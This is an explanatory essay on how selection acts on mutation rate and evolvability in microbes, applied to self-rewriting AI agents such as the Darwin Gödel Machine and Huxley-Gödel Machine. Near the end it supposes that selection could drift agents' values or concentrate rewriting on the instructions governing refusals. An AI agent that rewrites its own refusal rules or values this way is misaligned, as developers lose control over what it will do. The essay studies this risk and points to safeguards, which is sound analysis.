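In the main example, harmful mutations are 100 times as common as beneficial ones, and a beneficial mutation raises fitness by 10% and sweeps about 18% of the time. Selection then favours mutators in populations larger than N_crit, about 550 individuals, and works against them in smaller ones. In a small population, drift can overwhelm selection for an ordinary beneficial gene, but it never makes the gene disadvantageous. A mutator does become disadvantageous, because it gains only by producing a beneficial mutation. As population size falls, this becomes too unlikely before drift is strong enough to overwhelm selection against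 the mutator's harmful mutations.

They tested the prediction in more than 800 competitions between normal yeast and a strain that mutated about 20 times as fast. The two strains started at roughly equal numbers. The effective population size was set by the *bottleneck*, the number of cells carried over at each transfer to fresh medium. Simulations had predicted that the advantage would reverse between 50 and 1,000 cells.

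| Cells at each bottleneck | Competitions | Mutators won | Mutators lost | Unresolved after 225–250 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 276 | 162 | 25 | 89 |
| 80 | 275 | 112 | 124 | 39 |
| 20 | 273 | 53 | 208 | 12 |

The winners' fitness also fits this explanation. In the large populations, every winning mutator population measured was fitter than its ancestor, as hitchhiking requires. In the small ones, some winning mutators were no fitter than their ancestors, or even less fit, so they had probably won by drift. The number of replicates makes this result much more secure than the apparent thresholds in the early chemostat experiments.

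At the other extreme, the normal strain won in the very large yeast populations described earlier. The calculation can't reproduce this because it gives every beneficial mutation the same effect, which leaves out rare mutations with very large benefits. In yeast, at least, mutators seem to do best in populations of intermediate size.

N_crit could be far smaller for AI agents than for microbes. Biological mutators need large populations mainly because random mutations are rarely beneficial. As an example with invented figures, if agents made five harmful rewrites for every useful one, and developers adopted half of the useful ones, N_crit would be 5/0.5, or ten agents.

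### Many improvements at once

The analysis so far assumes that sweeps happen one at a time. Under clonal interference, a lineage with a single beneficial mutation usually loses to one with two or three. The eventual winner comes from a small group of the fittest cells, which have about q more beneficial mutations than the average cell. The descendants of a cell in this group must still gain about q more, in competition with the rest of the group, before they take over.

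This amplifies selection on mutators. In each of the q rounds, a mutator lineage is r times as likely as a normal one to find the next beneficial mutation, and in each round its load also shrinks it. The rounds come at fairly regular intervals, so strong mutators can no longer rely on an early sweep. The scaled fixation probability becomes roughly

[r × e^(−Ud(r − 1)T)]^q

where T is now the time between rounds. The last column of the table uses q = 3.

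| Change in mutation rate, r | UdT | Inside the bracket | Scaled fixation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 (no load) | 10 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 4.1 | 67 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.005 | about 0.0000001 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 (an antimutator) | 1 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

A tenfold mutator therefore does much better than the 5.3 it scored when sweeps happened one at a time. A hundredfold mutator, which had a good chance in that case, now has almost none. Clonal interference strengthens selection for mutators, but over a narrower range of mutation rates.

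The amplification can be large. In the simulations of *Selection on mutators is not frequency-dependent*, a single hundredfold mutator scored about 5,600, while the race formula gives at most 100. Many lineages were competing, because with 10 million cells and one beneficial mutation per million births, about ten new beneficial mutations arose every generation. An exponent of 2 would turn 100 into 10,000 before subtracting the load.

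### The stable rate

The last two rows of the table show that at UdT = 1 selection opposes both doubling and halving the mutation rate. If x is the value of UdT before the change, and the change multiplies the mutation rate by r, then UdT becomes rx, provided that T stays the same. (Under clonal interference T depends only weakly on the mutation rate.) The expression inside the bracket then equals the new value of xe^(−x) divided by the old one. Selection favours any change that raises xe^(−x), whether it comes from a mutator or an antimutator.

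The quantity xe^(−x) is 0.09 at x = 0.1, peaks at 0.37 at x = 1, and falls to 0.0005 at x = 10. The mutation rate at the peak is stable because any change from it lowers xe^(−x). At that rate, a lineage acquires an average of one harmful mutation per round of improvement. The stable rate depends mainly on the size of the typical benefit, and much less on population size or how common beneficial mutations are.

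When sweeps happen one at a time, there is no such peak, because doubling the mutation rate doubles Ud but halves T, so UdT stays the same. If UdT is above 1, selection keeps favouring lower rates until something else stops the fall. If it is below 1, selection favours higher rates until sweeps begin to interfere with one another or the load approaches the size of the gains. This assumes that mutators raise the rates of harmful and beneficial mutations by the same factor, which is not true of changes that improve the quality of mutations.

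Competition between lineages sets the stable mutation rate, which need not be the rate at which the population adapts fastest. Suppose that every harmful mutation is severe enough for selection to remove it quickly. Such mutations hardly slow the population's adaptation, so a higher mutation rate always speeds it up, if only slightly. But a lineage with a higher rate still loses more offspring to harmful mutations. Above the stable rate, an antimutator can therefore win, even though the population adapts more slowly after the antimutator takes over.

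Real populations may not keep adapting faster as the mutation rate rises past the stable rate. Sprouffske and colleagues conclude from their *E. coli* populations that harmful effects begin to outweigh beneficial ones at modest mutation rates, like those of bacteria in the wild. In most theoretical models, this happens at higher rates. The models' results depend on how severe the harmful mutations are. In the simulations of *Impacts of mutation effects and population size on mutation rate*, the distribution of harmful effects had little influence on the population's best mutation rate, unless a large share of the effects were very mild.

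There is also an upper limit on the mutation rate that doesn't depend on such details. *Interference effects of deleterious and beneficial mutations in large asexual populations* (2018) reports that once the mutation rate exceeds the fitness gain from a beneficial mutation, the chance that such a mutation spreads falls towards zero. Above a critical rate, adaptation slows exponentially as the mutation rate rises, and a larger population no longer helps. The simulations of Wylie and colleagues show the same limit for mutators, which lose their advantage when harmful mutations accumulate in their lineage faster than a beneficial one can spread the lineage through the population.

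### Overshoot

Selection can favour a mutator that raises the mutation rate past the stable rate. If the population starts at a tenth of the stable rate, the most favoured mutator raises the rate tenfold. But selection can favour any increase up to about 37-fold, to 3.7 times the stable rate, because xe^(−x) is still higher than at the start. From a hundredth of the stable rate, it can favour increases of up to about 650-fold. After a jump past the stable rate, selection immediately starts to favour antimutators, even though neither the environment nor the supply of beneficial mutations has changed.

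Overshoot might explain the LTEE population in which the mutation rate rose about 100-fold and then fell by half. If the rate started at 2% of the stable rate, jumped to twice the stable rate, and then fell back to it, the original mutator would have been about 2,600 times as likely to take over as a neutral variant, with q = 3. The antimutator that halved the rate would have been only 2.5 times as likely. Overshoot could therefore produce the rise and then the fall, but the fall looks too weakly favoured for two lineages to have evolved it independently within several thousand generations.

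The other explanation is that the stable rate fell because adaptation was slowing. In this model, the stable rate falls when beneficial mutations bring smaller benefits, but it hardly changes when they become rarer. Under the model that Wiser and colleagues fitted to the LTEE, the benefits shrank by at most about 20% in the roughly 4,000 generations between the two changes. That seems slightly too little to halve the stable rate. A small direct advantage of the antimutator would also be enough, but such advantages are hard to measure because the load masks them.

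*Fixation probability of a nonmutator in a large population of asexual mutators* (2017) analyzes the same event by treating the antimutator as a beneficial mutation whose benefit is the load of harmful mutations it avoids. The antimutator is more likely to take over when the mutators around it are stronger, because stronger mutators carry more harmful mutations. Its chance can fall if the mutators are still acquiring beneficial mutations, which offset some of the load. This fits the timing in the LTEE, where the mutation rate fell only after fitness gains had slowed considerably.

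### Could the rate keep rising?

In the model so far, selection lowers the mutation rate whenever it rises too far, but Paul Sniegowski and Philip Gerrish have argued that it might not. In their mutation rate catastrophe hypothesis, the rate ratchets upward because mutators raise it more often than antimutators lower it.

The disagreement is partly about how quickly a mutator's load builds up. By Lynch's reasoning, the load after t generations is Ud(r − 1)(1 − e^(−st)). If each harmful mutation lowers fitness by 10% (s = 0.1), nearly all of the load has built up within 100 generations. If each lowers it by 0.1% (s = 0.001), only about a tenth has, and a sweep may be over by then. An antimutator's benefit takes just as long to appear. The calculation of the stable rate avoids both delays by assuming that harmful mutations are severe.

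Sniegowski and Gerrish (2008), in *Evolution of the genomic mutation rate*, simulated the ratchet in populations of 10,000 asexual individuals. By default, 10% of mutations were harmful and 0.03% beneficial, while 0.1% raised the mutation rate and 0.01% lowered it. Fitness rose at first and pulled the mutation rate up with it. Fitness then peaked and fell while the mutation rate kept rising, and the population died out.

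Their equation for the average mutation rate has the two parts of the Price equation:

change in average μ = Cov(x, μ) + fM × mM × (average of μ²)

Here μ is an individual's mutation rate, x is its fitness, fM is the fraction of mutations that raise the rate, and mM is the average size of the increase. The covariance term measures hitchhiking. The second term is mutation pressure, which operates without selection. It contains the square of μ because individuals with a high rate produce more mutator mutations, and each of these raises a rate that is already high. In one of the paper's examples, hitchhiking dominates until about generation 40,000, and mutation pressure does afterwards.

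According to the slides, extinction follows if harmful mutations outnumber beneficial ones, some beneficial ones exist, and mutations that raise the mutation rate outnumber those that lower it. Almost every asexual organism probably meets these conditions. Sniegowski and Gerrish point out that this implies most organisms should be extinct by now, and they list recombination and much larger populations among the things still to study. The LTEE is evidence against a rapid ratchet toward extinction, since its mutator populations have survived for tens of thousands of generations and several have lowered their mutation rates.

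The mutation rate at which a population would fail is easier to estimate. If harmful mutations occur at an average rate of Ud per offspring, a fraction e^(−Ud) of offspring have no new ones. Bacteria divide in two, so at least half of the offspring must be viable to maintain the population. If only those without new harmful mutations are viable in the long run, the population shrinks once Ud exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. Beneficial mutations can delay or prevent this.

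Average fitness can start to decline well before that. *Genomic mutation rates that neutralize adaptive evolution and natural selection* (Gerrish, Colato and Sniegowski, 2012) compares how much selection raises average fitness each generation with how much new mutations lower it. The gain equals the variance in fitness, and the loss equals the mutation rate times the mutations' average harm. With one mutation per ten genomes and an average harm of 1%, the loss is 0.1% per generation. Average fitness then declines if the variance is below 0.001, a standard deviation of about 3%.

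Raising the mutation rate also raises this threshold, because more mutation creates more variance for selection to act on. In a simulation, Gerrish and colleagues repeatedly raised the mutation rate to keep the loss 10% above the variance. The rate they needed rose for a long time and levelled off only when the variance reached its maximum, which depends on population size. They also give a condition for selection itself to stop working, which is roughly that the harmful mutation rate exceeds the fittest type's lead over the population's average. That type then loses members to mutation faster than its advantage can replace them.

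Sniegowski and Gerrish tested part of the ratchet by growing six populations of *E. coli* double mutators, which have about 4,000 times the normal mutation rate, alongside populations of single mutators. All six double-mutator populations died out between days 93 and 98, after roughly 1,800 generations, while the single mutators survived. But the double mutators' harmful mutation rate was probably above 0.8 from the start, which exceeds the lethal threshold. The experiment therefore shows that such a rate is fatal, but it doesn't show that hitchhiking would raise a population's mutation rate that high.

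In a later experiment, Sniegowski and colleagues started with a lower mutation rate and let it evolve. They kept 30 populations of single mutators for about 900 generations, then measured the mutation rates of 150 clones. The rate had risen in 9% of clones, fallen in 23%, and stayed about the same in 68%. In one population all five sampled clones had higher rates, as the ratchet predicts, but in another all five had lower rates. Every population had become fitter, but there was no detectable relationship between a clone's fitness and its mutation rate. The ratchet may take longer than 900 generations, but these results look more like instability in both directions than a steady climb.

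### Why are mutation rates so low?

Most organisms have very low mutation rates, and the leading explanation for why the rates don't fall further is the *drift barrier*. It assumes that selection against harmful mutations always pushes the rate down, and that hitchhiking with beneficial ones is too weak to matter. As the rate falls, each further reduction brings a smaller fitness benefit. Once that benefit is smaller than 1/(2Ne), where Ne is the *effective population size* (the size that determines how strong drift is), chance outweighs selection and the rate stops falling.

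This account predicts lower mutation rates in species with larger effective populations. *Drift-barrier hypothesis and mutation-rate evolution* reports this pattern and also finds lower rates per site in species with more coding DNA. Lynch (2016) adds that some species have rates more than 1,000 times lower than others, so the species with higher rates are evidently less accurate than biochemistry allows. He finds no direct evidence that selection generally tunes mutation rates to promote adaptation. He argues that anyone who thinks it does must explain why microbes have much lower rates than vertebrates.

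Liu and Zhang (2021), in *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast*, tested whether yeast's mutation rate is at the drift barrier by almost eliminating selection. If the rate is already at the barrier, random mutations should nearly always raise it, because it has little room to fall. If selection holds the rate above the barrier, random mutations should often lower it. They started 96 lines from a yeast strain with a repair gene disabled to speed up the experiment. Over about 1,500 generations, they reduced each line to a single cell 80 times, which left selection with almost no effect. They then restored the gene and measured the mutation rate.

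Among 44 usable lines, the mutation rate had risen significantly in 19 and fallen significantly in 13, by at least half in ten of those 13. The rates of seven natural strains were also far more alike than they would be without selection, and the pattern implied that selection opposes both increases and decreases. Liu and Zhang estimate that yeast's harmful mutation rate is over 3,000 times its drift barrier. By the same method, the rate is about 2,000 times the barrier in *E. coli* and about 19 times in humans.

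This is strong evidence against the drift barrier in yeast, and it also bears on the ratchet. Mutations that lower the mutation rate can't be very rare if so many lines ended up with lower rates than they started with. The experiment doesn't give their exact frequency, because each line had accumulated several hundred mutations and shows only their combined effect. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* likewise reports that antimutators emerged quickly in asexual populations that lacked mismatch repair. It still describes the drift barrier as the best explanation so far for the differences between species, so this kind of evidence has not settled the dispute.

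The yeast evidence also doesn't show that hitchhiking keeps mutation rates up. Liu and Zhang say they can't tell from their data whether the cause is hitchhiking or the direct burden of accuracy, meaning the time and energy that cells use for proofreading and repair. They think the direct burden is more likely to hold the rate steadily above the barrier, with hitchhiking raising it further from time to time. One gene they identified, *PSP2*, illustrates how such a burden might affect cells. Deleting it cut the mutation rate by 42%, but also slowed growth in some conditions and impaired the cell's recycling of its own components.

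## Does selection favour changing more, or changing better?

Mutators make every kind of mutation more common, but other heritable differences change how beneficial mutations are or where they occur, without changing their number. Similarly, one lineage of AI agents might rewrite itself more often, while another chooses better rewrites or limits them to the parts of its code where they tend to help. If selection mainly favours frequent rewriting, agents become less stable as they improve, but if it mainly favours better rewriting, an agent could improve quickly while most of it stayed the same.

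Biologists call a lineage's capacity to produce useful heritable change its *evolvability*. Ferrare and Good (*Evolution of evolvability in rapidly adapting populations*, 2024) calculated how strongly selection acts on it in large asexual populations, where many beneficial mutations compete at once. They found that variants that raise the benefit of future mutations do far better than variants that raise the number of those mutations by the same factor.

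### Larger gains or more of them

When sweeps happen one at a time, the size of each mutation's benefit matters as much as the rate at which beneficial mutations arise. Most beneficial mutations die out by chance while they are still rare, and one that raises fitness by s survives with a probability of about 2s. Doubling the benefit therefore doubles the number of mutations that survive, just as doubling the rate does. The supplement to *Evolution of evolvability in rapidly adapting populations* shows that, in this case, a variant's scaled fixation probability is roughly the factor by which it changes the rate multiplied by the factor by which it changes the benefit.

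Under clonal interference, the two come apart. Let Ub be the rate at which each individual produces beneficial mutations per generation, and suppose that each of these raises fitness by sb. A variant changes the values to Ub′ or sb′. If p is its scaled fixation probability, N is the population size and log is the natural logarithm, a change in benefit gives

log p ≈ [1 − (sb/sb′)²] × log √(N·sb × N·Ub)

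and a change in rate gives

log p ≈ (xc/sb) × log(Ub′/Ub)

Here xc is the fitness lead of the fittest individuals over the population average, so xc/sb is that lead counted in beneficial mutations. The rate formula is the earlier one for competing lineages without the load, with xc/sb in place of q. Both formulas are approximations, and the benefit formula holds only for moderate changes.

Ferrare and Good checked their theory against simulations. One simulated population had 100 million individuals, a benefit of 1% per mutation and one beneficial mutation per 100,000 births, which makes xc/sb about 4. The formulas give the following scaled fixation probabilities for these values.

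| Increase | Sweeps one at a time, rate or benefit | Clonal interference, rate | Clonal interference, benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 1.2 | 2 | 24 |
| 1.5 times | 1.5 | 5 | 320 |
| 2 times | 2 | 16 | 2,400 |

An ordinary mutation that raises its carrier's fitness by 1% scores about 1,000 in this population. To match that score, a variant must make future mutations 1.7 times as beneficial or 5.6 times as frequent. Ferrare and Good describe a wider gap, in which the rate must rise by several orders of magnitude. The formulas give a gap that wide only if beneficial mutations are much rarer than in this example.

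Larger benefits help a lineage more than a higher mutation rate does, because their effect compounds. A higher mutation rate raises the lineage's chances by the same factor at each of the xc/sb steps to a takeover. With larger benefits, the factor increases at each step. After j steps the lineage grows faster by j × (sb′ − sb), so it has more and more cells in which the next mutation can occur. It also needs fewer steps to take over.

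So a lineage can change less often and still win. Suppose a variant doubles the benefit of each mutation but produces only a tenth as many beneficial ones. When sweeps happen one at a time, its score is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, so selection works against it. In the population of 100 million, the combined formula gives a score of about 240, so selection favours it.

The average quality of mutations matters less than the supply of very good ones. In another simulated population, where benefits varied, the mutations that typically took over were about 8.5 times as beneficial as the average beneficial mutation. Selection can strongly favour a variant that makes a few more mutations of this size, even if the average barely changes. Selection hardly responds to the loss of many small improvements. The change in evolvability doesn't have to be permanent either. In the simulations, variants did almost as well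 when their descendants returned to normal evolvability after two or three mutations.

### Winning from behind, and dead ends

In large populations, an evolvable lineage can win even if its immediate fitness disadvantage is larger than the benefit of a typical mutation. When beneficial mutations sweep through the population one at a time, a much smaller disadvantage is enough to make it lose.

Ferrare and Good's example comes from the LTEE. Woods, Barrick and colleagues (2011), in *Second-Order Selection for Evolvability in a Large Escherichia coli Population*, revived bacteria frozen at generation 500. They compared two clones from the lineage that later took over with two from lineages that died out. The eventual winners were 4.4% less fit, a gap that would have wiped them out within about 350 generations had it stayed constant. Woods and colleagues then restarted evolution ten times from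 each clone. After 883 generations, the winners' descendants were 1.4% fitter on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 2.6%. (These are Ferrare and Good's conversions. On the original scale the winners went from 6.3% behind to 2.1% ahead.)

The winners did not mutate more often. Woods and colleagues found 16 new mutations in four sequenced descendants of the winners and 15 in four of the losers. The difference lay partly in one gene, *spoT*. One *spoT* mutation raises the ancestor's fitness by about 9%. It was also highly beneficial in the winners but had no measurable effect in the losers, apparently because an earlier beneficial mutation had cancelled its effect. Mutations in *spoT* appeared in 6 of the winners' 20 restarted populations and in none of the losers' 20. Since the winners' other 14 populations had no *spoT* mutation, other genes probably contributed too.

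Ferrare and Good also consider a dead-end variant, which brings an immediate benefit but makes every further beneficial mutation impossible, so adaptation stops once it has taken over. Selection favours even this variant if the benefit exceeds about 0.4xc. Its lineage has to take over before its fittest rivals catch up, which it can do if it starts at least √2 × xc, or 1.41xc, above the average fitness. The fittest individuals already have a lead of xc, so a variant that arises among them has to add only 0.41xc. In the population of 100 million, that is less than the benefit of two ordinary mutations.

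By analogy, an agent that stopped rewriting itself could still displace agents that kept improving, if it started far enough ahead and copying was fast.

### Mutation confined to one place

Mutations can also become more useful by occurring in the right place. Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, selected for this in the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. In unshaken tubes, the species evolves back and forth between a type that makes cellulose and forms a mat at the surface and a type that makes no cellulose. The mat favours mutants that live in it without making cellulose. Those mutants use up the oxygen below, which favours mat-forming again.

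Each of four populations had eight lineages in separate tubes. Mat-formers had six days to produce non-cellulose mutants, which then had three days to produce mat-formers. The researchers started each new tube from a single colony of the new type, so every switch needed a fresh mutation. A lineage that failed to switch went extinct and was replaced by a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage. Fast-growing cells still outcompeted slower ones within each tube, but over many rounds the lineages that switched most reliably replaced the others.

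One population died out at the 48th switch. Two evolved ordinary mutators, with mutation rates 300 and 350 times normal across the genome. In the fourth, which went through 80 switches, one lineage evolved a very high mutation rate at a single site while its genome-wide rate stayed the same.

That site is in a gene that helps control cellulose production. When copying its DNA, the cell sometimes slips and copies a seven-letter sequence there twice. The extra copy disables the gene, which turns cellulose production on, and losing that copy turns production off again. Each added copy makes further slips more likely. With one extra copy, the local mutation rate was about 450 times the original, and with five it was over 10,000 times the original. Max Planck Society's *Adaptation with foresight* gives the increase as up to 10,000 times.

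This did not require foresight, because each of the 24 other mutations the gene acquired before the repeat began to expand had produced a useful switch at the time. Some of them also made the gene more active, eventually by a factor of 30, and high activity makes slipping more likely. Once lineages were switching through the repeat, extinctions fell from 26% to 10% per switch. When Barnett and colleagues later required a switch every 24 hours from populations a thirtieth of the size, the surviving lineages ended with eight extra copies on average, and some had 16.

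The experiment shows that selection can confine rapid mutation to a useful part of the genome, but not that it usually does. The same procedure produced genome-wide mutators twice and a local one once, and four populations are too few to estimate the odds. Barnett and colleagues call their procedure "contrived" and expect such strict selection on lineages to be uncommon in nature, except among microbes that infect a host. A reviewer of the preprint of *Experimental evolution of evolvability* suspected that the procedure worked because selection among cells and selection among lineages happened in separate steps. Developers who test agents in rounds, delete those that fail and copy the survivors would be using a similar procedure, so the artificial setup matters less for AI than for natural bacteria.

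The local mutator was also associated with mutations elsewhere in the genome. When lineages stopped making cellulose through a mutation in the repeat, 21% of the switches came with these additional mutations, compared with 6% of switches by other means. At least some of the additional mutations were beneficial. Barnett and colleagues' explanation is that cells that switch early have more time left in the tube to adapt in other ways.

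A lineage facing new problems may still benefit from changing more, even if its mutations are well placed. In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024) evolved self-copying computer programs in an environment that alternated between rewarding two sets of logical tasks. When it switched about every 30 generations, the most common program at the end had a median of about 46,000 mutants, one or two mutations away, that were perfectly suited to the other environment. In a constant environment the median was 1. Mutation rates also rose when the researchers let them evolve. The well-placed mutations helped programs readapt to environments their ancestors had met, whereas the higher rates helped in new ones.

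How general this is remains uncertain. Petak, Frati and colleagues (2025), in *The variability of evolvability*, simulated populations in 105 pairs of alternating environments. In some pairs, populations evolved so that a few mutations turned a form suited to one environment into a form suited to the other. In others, the same individual could develop into either form without mutating.

### Evolvability that pays for itself

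Evolvability may also increase without being selected for its future benefits. In *Adaptive evolvability through direct selection instead of indirect, second-order selection*, Wagner (2022) argues that indirect selection for evolvability works only under restrictive conditions, but that some mutations avoid these conditions because they improve present fitness and evolvability together.

The main example is an experiment from Wagner's own group on a yellow fluorescent protein. For four rounds of mutation and selection, the researchers kept only the brightest 20% of yellow cells in some populations and any cell that glowed yellow in others. A third set of populations had no selection. The researchers then selected every population equally strongly for green. The populations that had been under strong selection for yellow became green faster and reached a brighter green.

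Several mutations that had spread in those populations helped the protein fold correctly. This immediately made the protein brighter. It also made it more robust, so later mutations did less damage and the protein could tolerate more of the changes that led towards green. Robustness accounted for more than 75% of each mutation's contribution to the later adaptation, so Wagner argues that the gain in evolvability was more than a by-product of brightness.

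Extra copies of a gene can have the same double effect. In *Salmonella* bacteria that depended on one enzyme for two jobs, cells first gained additional copies of its gene. These helped immediately by increasing the supply of the enzyme, and they also provided more copies in which a useful mutation could occur. Some copies then evolved to do the second job well while others kept doing the first.

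Wagner acknowledges limits to the argument. When a mutation brings both kinds of benefit, selection for evolvability can't fully explain its success, and the two benefits are hard to separate in whole organisms. Mutations that help in both ways may also be a minority. In one study of two enzymes, over 40% of the mutations that made the protein more soluble, a property related to stability, reduced fitness. By one estimate, almost 99% of DNA duplications in fruit flies are harmful.

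Competition between lineages could also work against evolvability. Wagner's later paper, *Evolvability-enhancing mutations in the fitness landscapes of an RNA and a protein*, suggests that clonal interference may eliminate evolvable variants with small immediate benefits when rivals have larger ones. This can happen in Ferrare and Good's model, as the dead end shows, but clonal interference also strengthens selection for evolvability there. The outcome depends on how large the rival's initial advantage is compared with the difference in future gains.

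Wagner uses "direct selection" in its usual sense, for selection on a present benefit such as brightness. A trait favoured in this way would keep spreading even if recombination separated it from every later improvement. Some accounts of the *Pseudomonas* experiment use the term differently. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* calls evolvability a direct target of selection there, because lineages that failed to change died.

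### Agents that choose and test their edits

An AI agent can try to predict which edit will help, test it and undo it if it fails. Prediction raises the benefit per edit, and testing removes many harmful edits. Ferrare and Good's formulas imply that selection would favour this skill much more strongly than a high rewrite rate if many improved agents compete at once and developers copy them whole. If improvements arrive one at a time, selection would favour the two about equally. Nobody has measured which case describes AI agents.

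Some evidence suggests that selection can improve artificial systems while making them change less. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, the networks' average fitness rose while their mutation rate fell, though the rate stayed far above that of most microbes. Their mutations were copying errors rather than chosen edits, so the result provides little evidence about whether selection favours skill at choosing edits.

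Wagner's route may be the easiest for agents. Clear, modular code with good tests can make an agent more reliable and easier to improve, and developers would keep such code for the reliability alone. Ranking coding agents by how well their descendants perform would also select for ease of improvement.

Skilled rewriting could reduce value drift, because an agent that needs fewer edits for each improvement has fewer chances to change its values by accident. But a single large edit may change them more than several small ones would. The theory can't settle this, because it describes each edit only by its effect on reproductive success. An edit that improves performance but also makes the agent less likely to refuse a request counts as a beneficial mutation, and it would pass a test that measures only performance.

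Confining rewriting to one region of an agent protects its values only if they lie outside that region, and selection places the region wherever change has been useful. In the *Pseudomonas* experiment, the region that changed was a switch for a trait whose best state kept reversing. Disease-causing bacteria have similar mutation-prone sites in genes that affect how they interact with their surroundings, which helps them survive the host's immune responses. Suppose that customers disagree about what an agent should refuse to do, and that developers make more copies of agents that adapt quickly to each customer. Selection could then concentrate rewriting on the instructions that govern refusals, while the rest of the agent stayed stable. Developers could prevent this by denying agents write access to those instructions, a protection that selection itself would not provide.

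## Do self-rewriting AI agents inherit a readiness to rewrite?

Several research systems now contain coding agents that edit their own code and pass the result to descendants. These systems can help test the first two conditions for hitchhiking, which are that agents inherit their rewrite rate and that they inherit it together with the gains it produces. So far, the systems show that agents inherit useful edits and, in one case, skill at making further edits. They don't show that agents inherit a tendency to edit more often, mainly because the software running the experiment usually decides when an agent edits itself.

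### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can prove this for most changes to a real AI system, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system (DGM) starts from a single coding agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The model is *frozen*, meaning that its weights never change, so everything that evolves is in the scaffold. Each iteration adds at most one agent:

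1. A search program picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far. It favours agents that score well and have few children, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own benchmark runs and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent receives this proposal as a programming task and builds the feature into its code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it shows basic competence it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to a larger set.
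5. The program adds the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent. Otherwise the program discards it.

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, where agents fix problems in real software projects, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The models in these experiments are now old, but the gains did not depend on one model. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the original model, the first agent's scaffold scored 19% on SWE-bench and the evolved one scored 59.5%.

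Skill at editing seems to have passed down the lineages as well. In a control experiment the original agent wrote every edit, and progress soon tapered off. Editing one's own code is a coding task, so an agent that inherits better coding tools can make better edits to itself.

The rule for choosing parents affects how far one lineage can spread. A follow-up system uses a similar rule, in which an agent's chance of selection is proportional to

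1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − m))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the agent's score, m is the average of the three best scores, and n is the number of its working children. Suppose that m is 0.45. An agent that scores 0.5 is then about eight times as likely to become a parent as one that scores 0.2, if neither has children. Once the stronger agent has eight children, it is slightly less likely to be chosen than the weaker one. But the penalty applies to the agent and not to its lineage, and its children start with no penalty. A successful lineage can therefore still fill much of the archive, and in the SWE-bench run many later agents built on a few key innovations.

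### Choosing parents by their descendants

DGM relies on the assumption that an agent that scores well will also have good descendants. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) found that this is often wrong. Some high-scoring agents have descendants that stagnate, while some weaker ones start lineages that keep improving. In a similar case from the long-term evolution experiment, the eventual winners were at first less fit than their rivals.

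Their Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) therefore rates an agent by its *clade*, which is the agent and all its descendants. The rating is the share of tests taken by the clade that it passed. For example, if an agent passed 10 tests out of 30 and its descendants passed 45 out of 70, the agent's own score is 33% but its clade's is 55%. HGM then picks the next parent at random, with better odds for agents with higher ratings.

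To compare the two approaches, Wang and colleagues calculated the correlation between each system's ratings and the best score that an agent's descendants reached. They included a third system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which also relies on benchmark scores. The weighted figures count ratings more heavily when they are based on more tests.

| System | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
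|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA (benchmark) | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| DGM (benchmark) | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| HGM (clade) | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

On the weighted measure, clade ratings correlated 0.78 and 0.63 with descendants' best performance, while benchmark scores correlated only 0.27 to 0.44. Wang and colleagues left the branch containing the best descendant out of each clade rating, because otherwise that descendant's results would help predict its own performance. They also left out the agent at the root. The remaining correlation means branches from the same ancestor tend to resemble each other, as they should if agents inherit something that matters. But they may resemble each other only because they share code that performs well. Clade ratings also pool more test results, and the lower noise could explain part of their lead. On SWE-bench, the lead almost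 disappears without the weighting.

The effect on the final agents was modest. On a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, the first agent solved 24, SICA's best agent 30, DGM's 32 and HGM's 34. HGM's clearer advantage was that it used less than half of DGM's computing time.

HGM also makes indirect selection an explicit criterion. It tracks how well each agent's descendants do and uses that record to choose which agents reproduce, whereas nothing in a population of bacteria tracks how well a mutator's descendants do. A trait that leads to better descendants can therefore give an agent more children even while the agent's own score is low. If agents differed in their rewrite rates, HGM would favour whichever rates produced the best descendants, whether high or low.

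### Who decides when an agent rewrites itself?

In DGM and HGM, a search program that the agents can't edit decides which agent to rewrite and when. Counting a lineage's rewrites would therefore measure how often the program chose it, not its readiness to change.

Agents can differ in the kind, quality and size of their edits. Size may depend more on the task than on ancestry. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system whose best Polyglot agent took four iterations and 8,677 added lines of code, or about 2,200 per iteration. Its best SWE-bench agent took eight iterations and 9,663 lines, about 1,200 per iteration. Weng and colleagues attribute the difference to the benchmarks, because Polyglot tasks mostly involve a single file while SWE-bench tasks often need coordinated changes to several.

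*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, relays the criticism that current approaches hard-code the improvement procedure and let only the thing being improved vary. Another survey, *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026), uses the term *meta-evolution* for changes to the mechanism that governs future evolution, including what, when, how and where to evolve. For rewrite rate to be an agent's own heritable trait, the agent has to control when it rewrites itself, or at least how much it changes each time.

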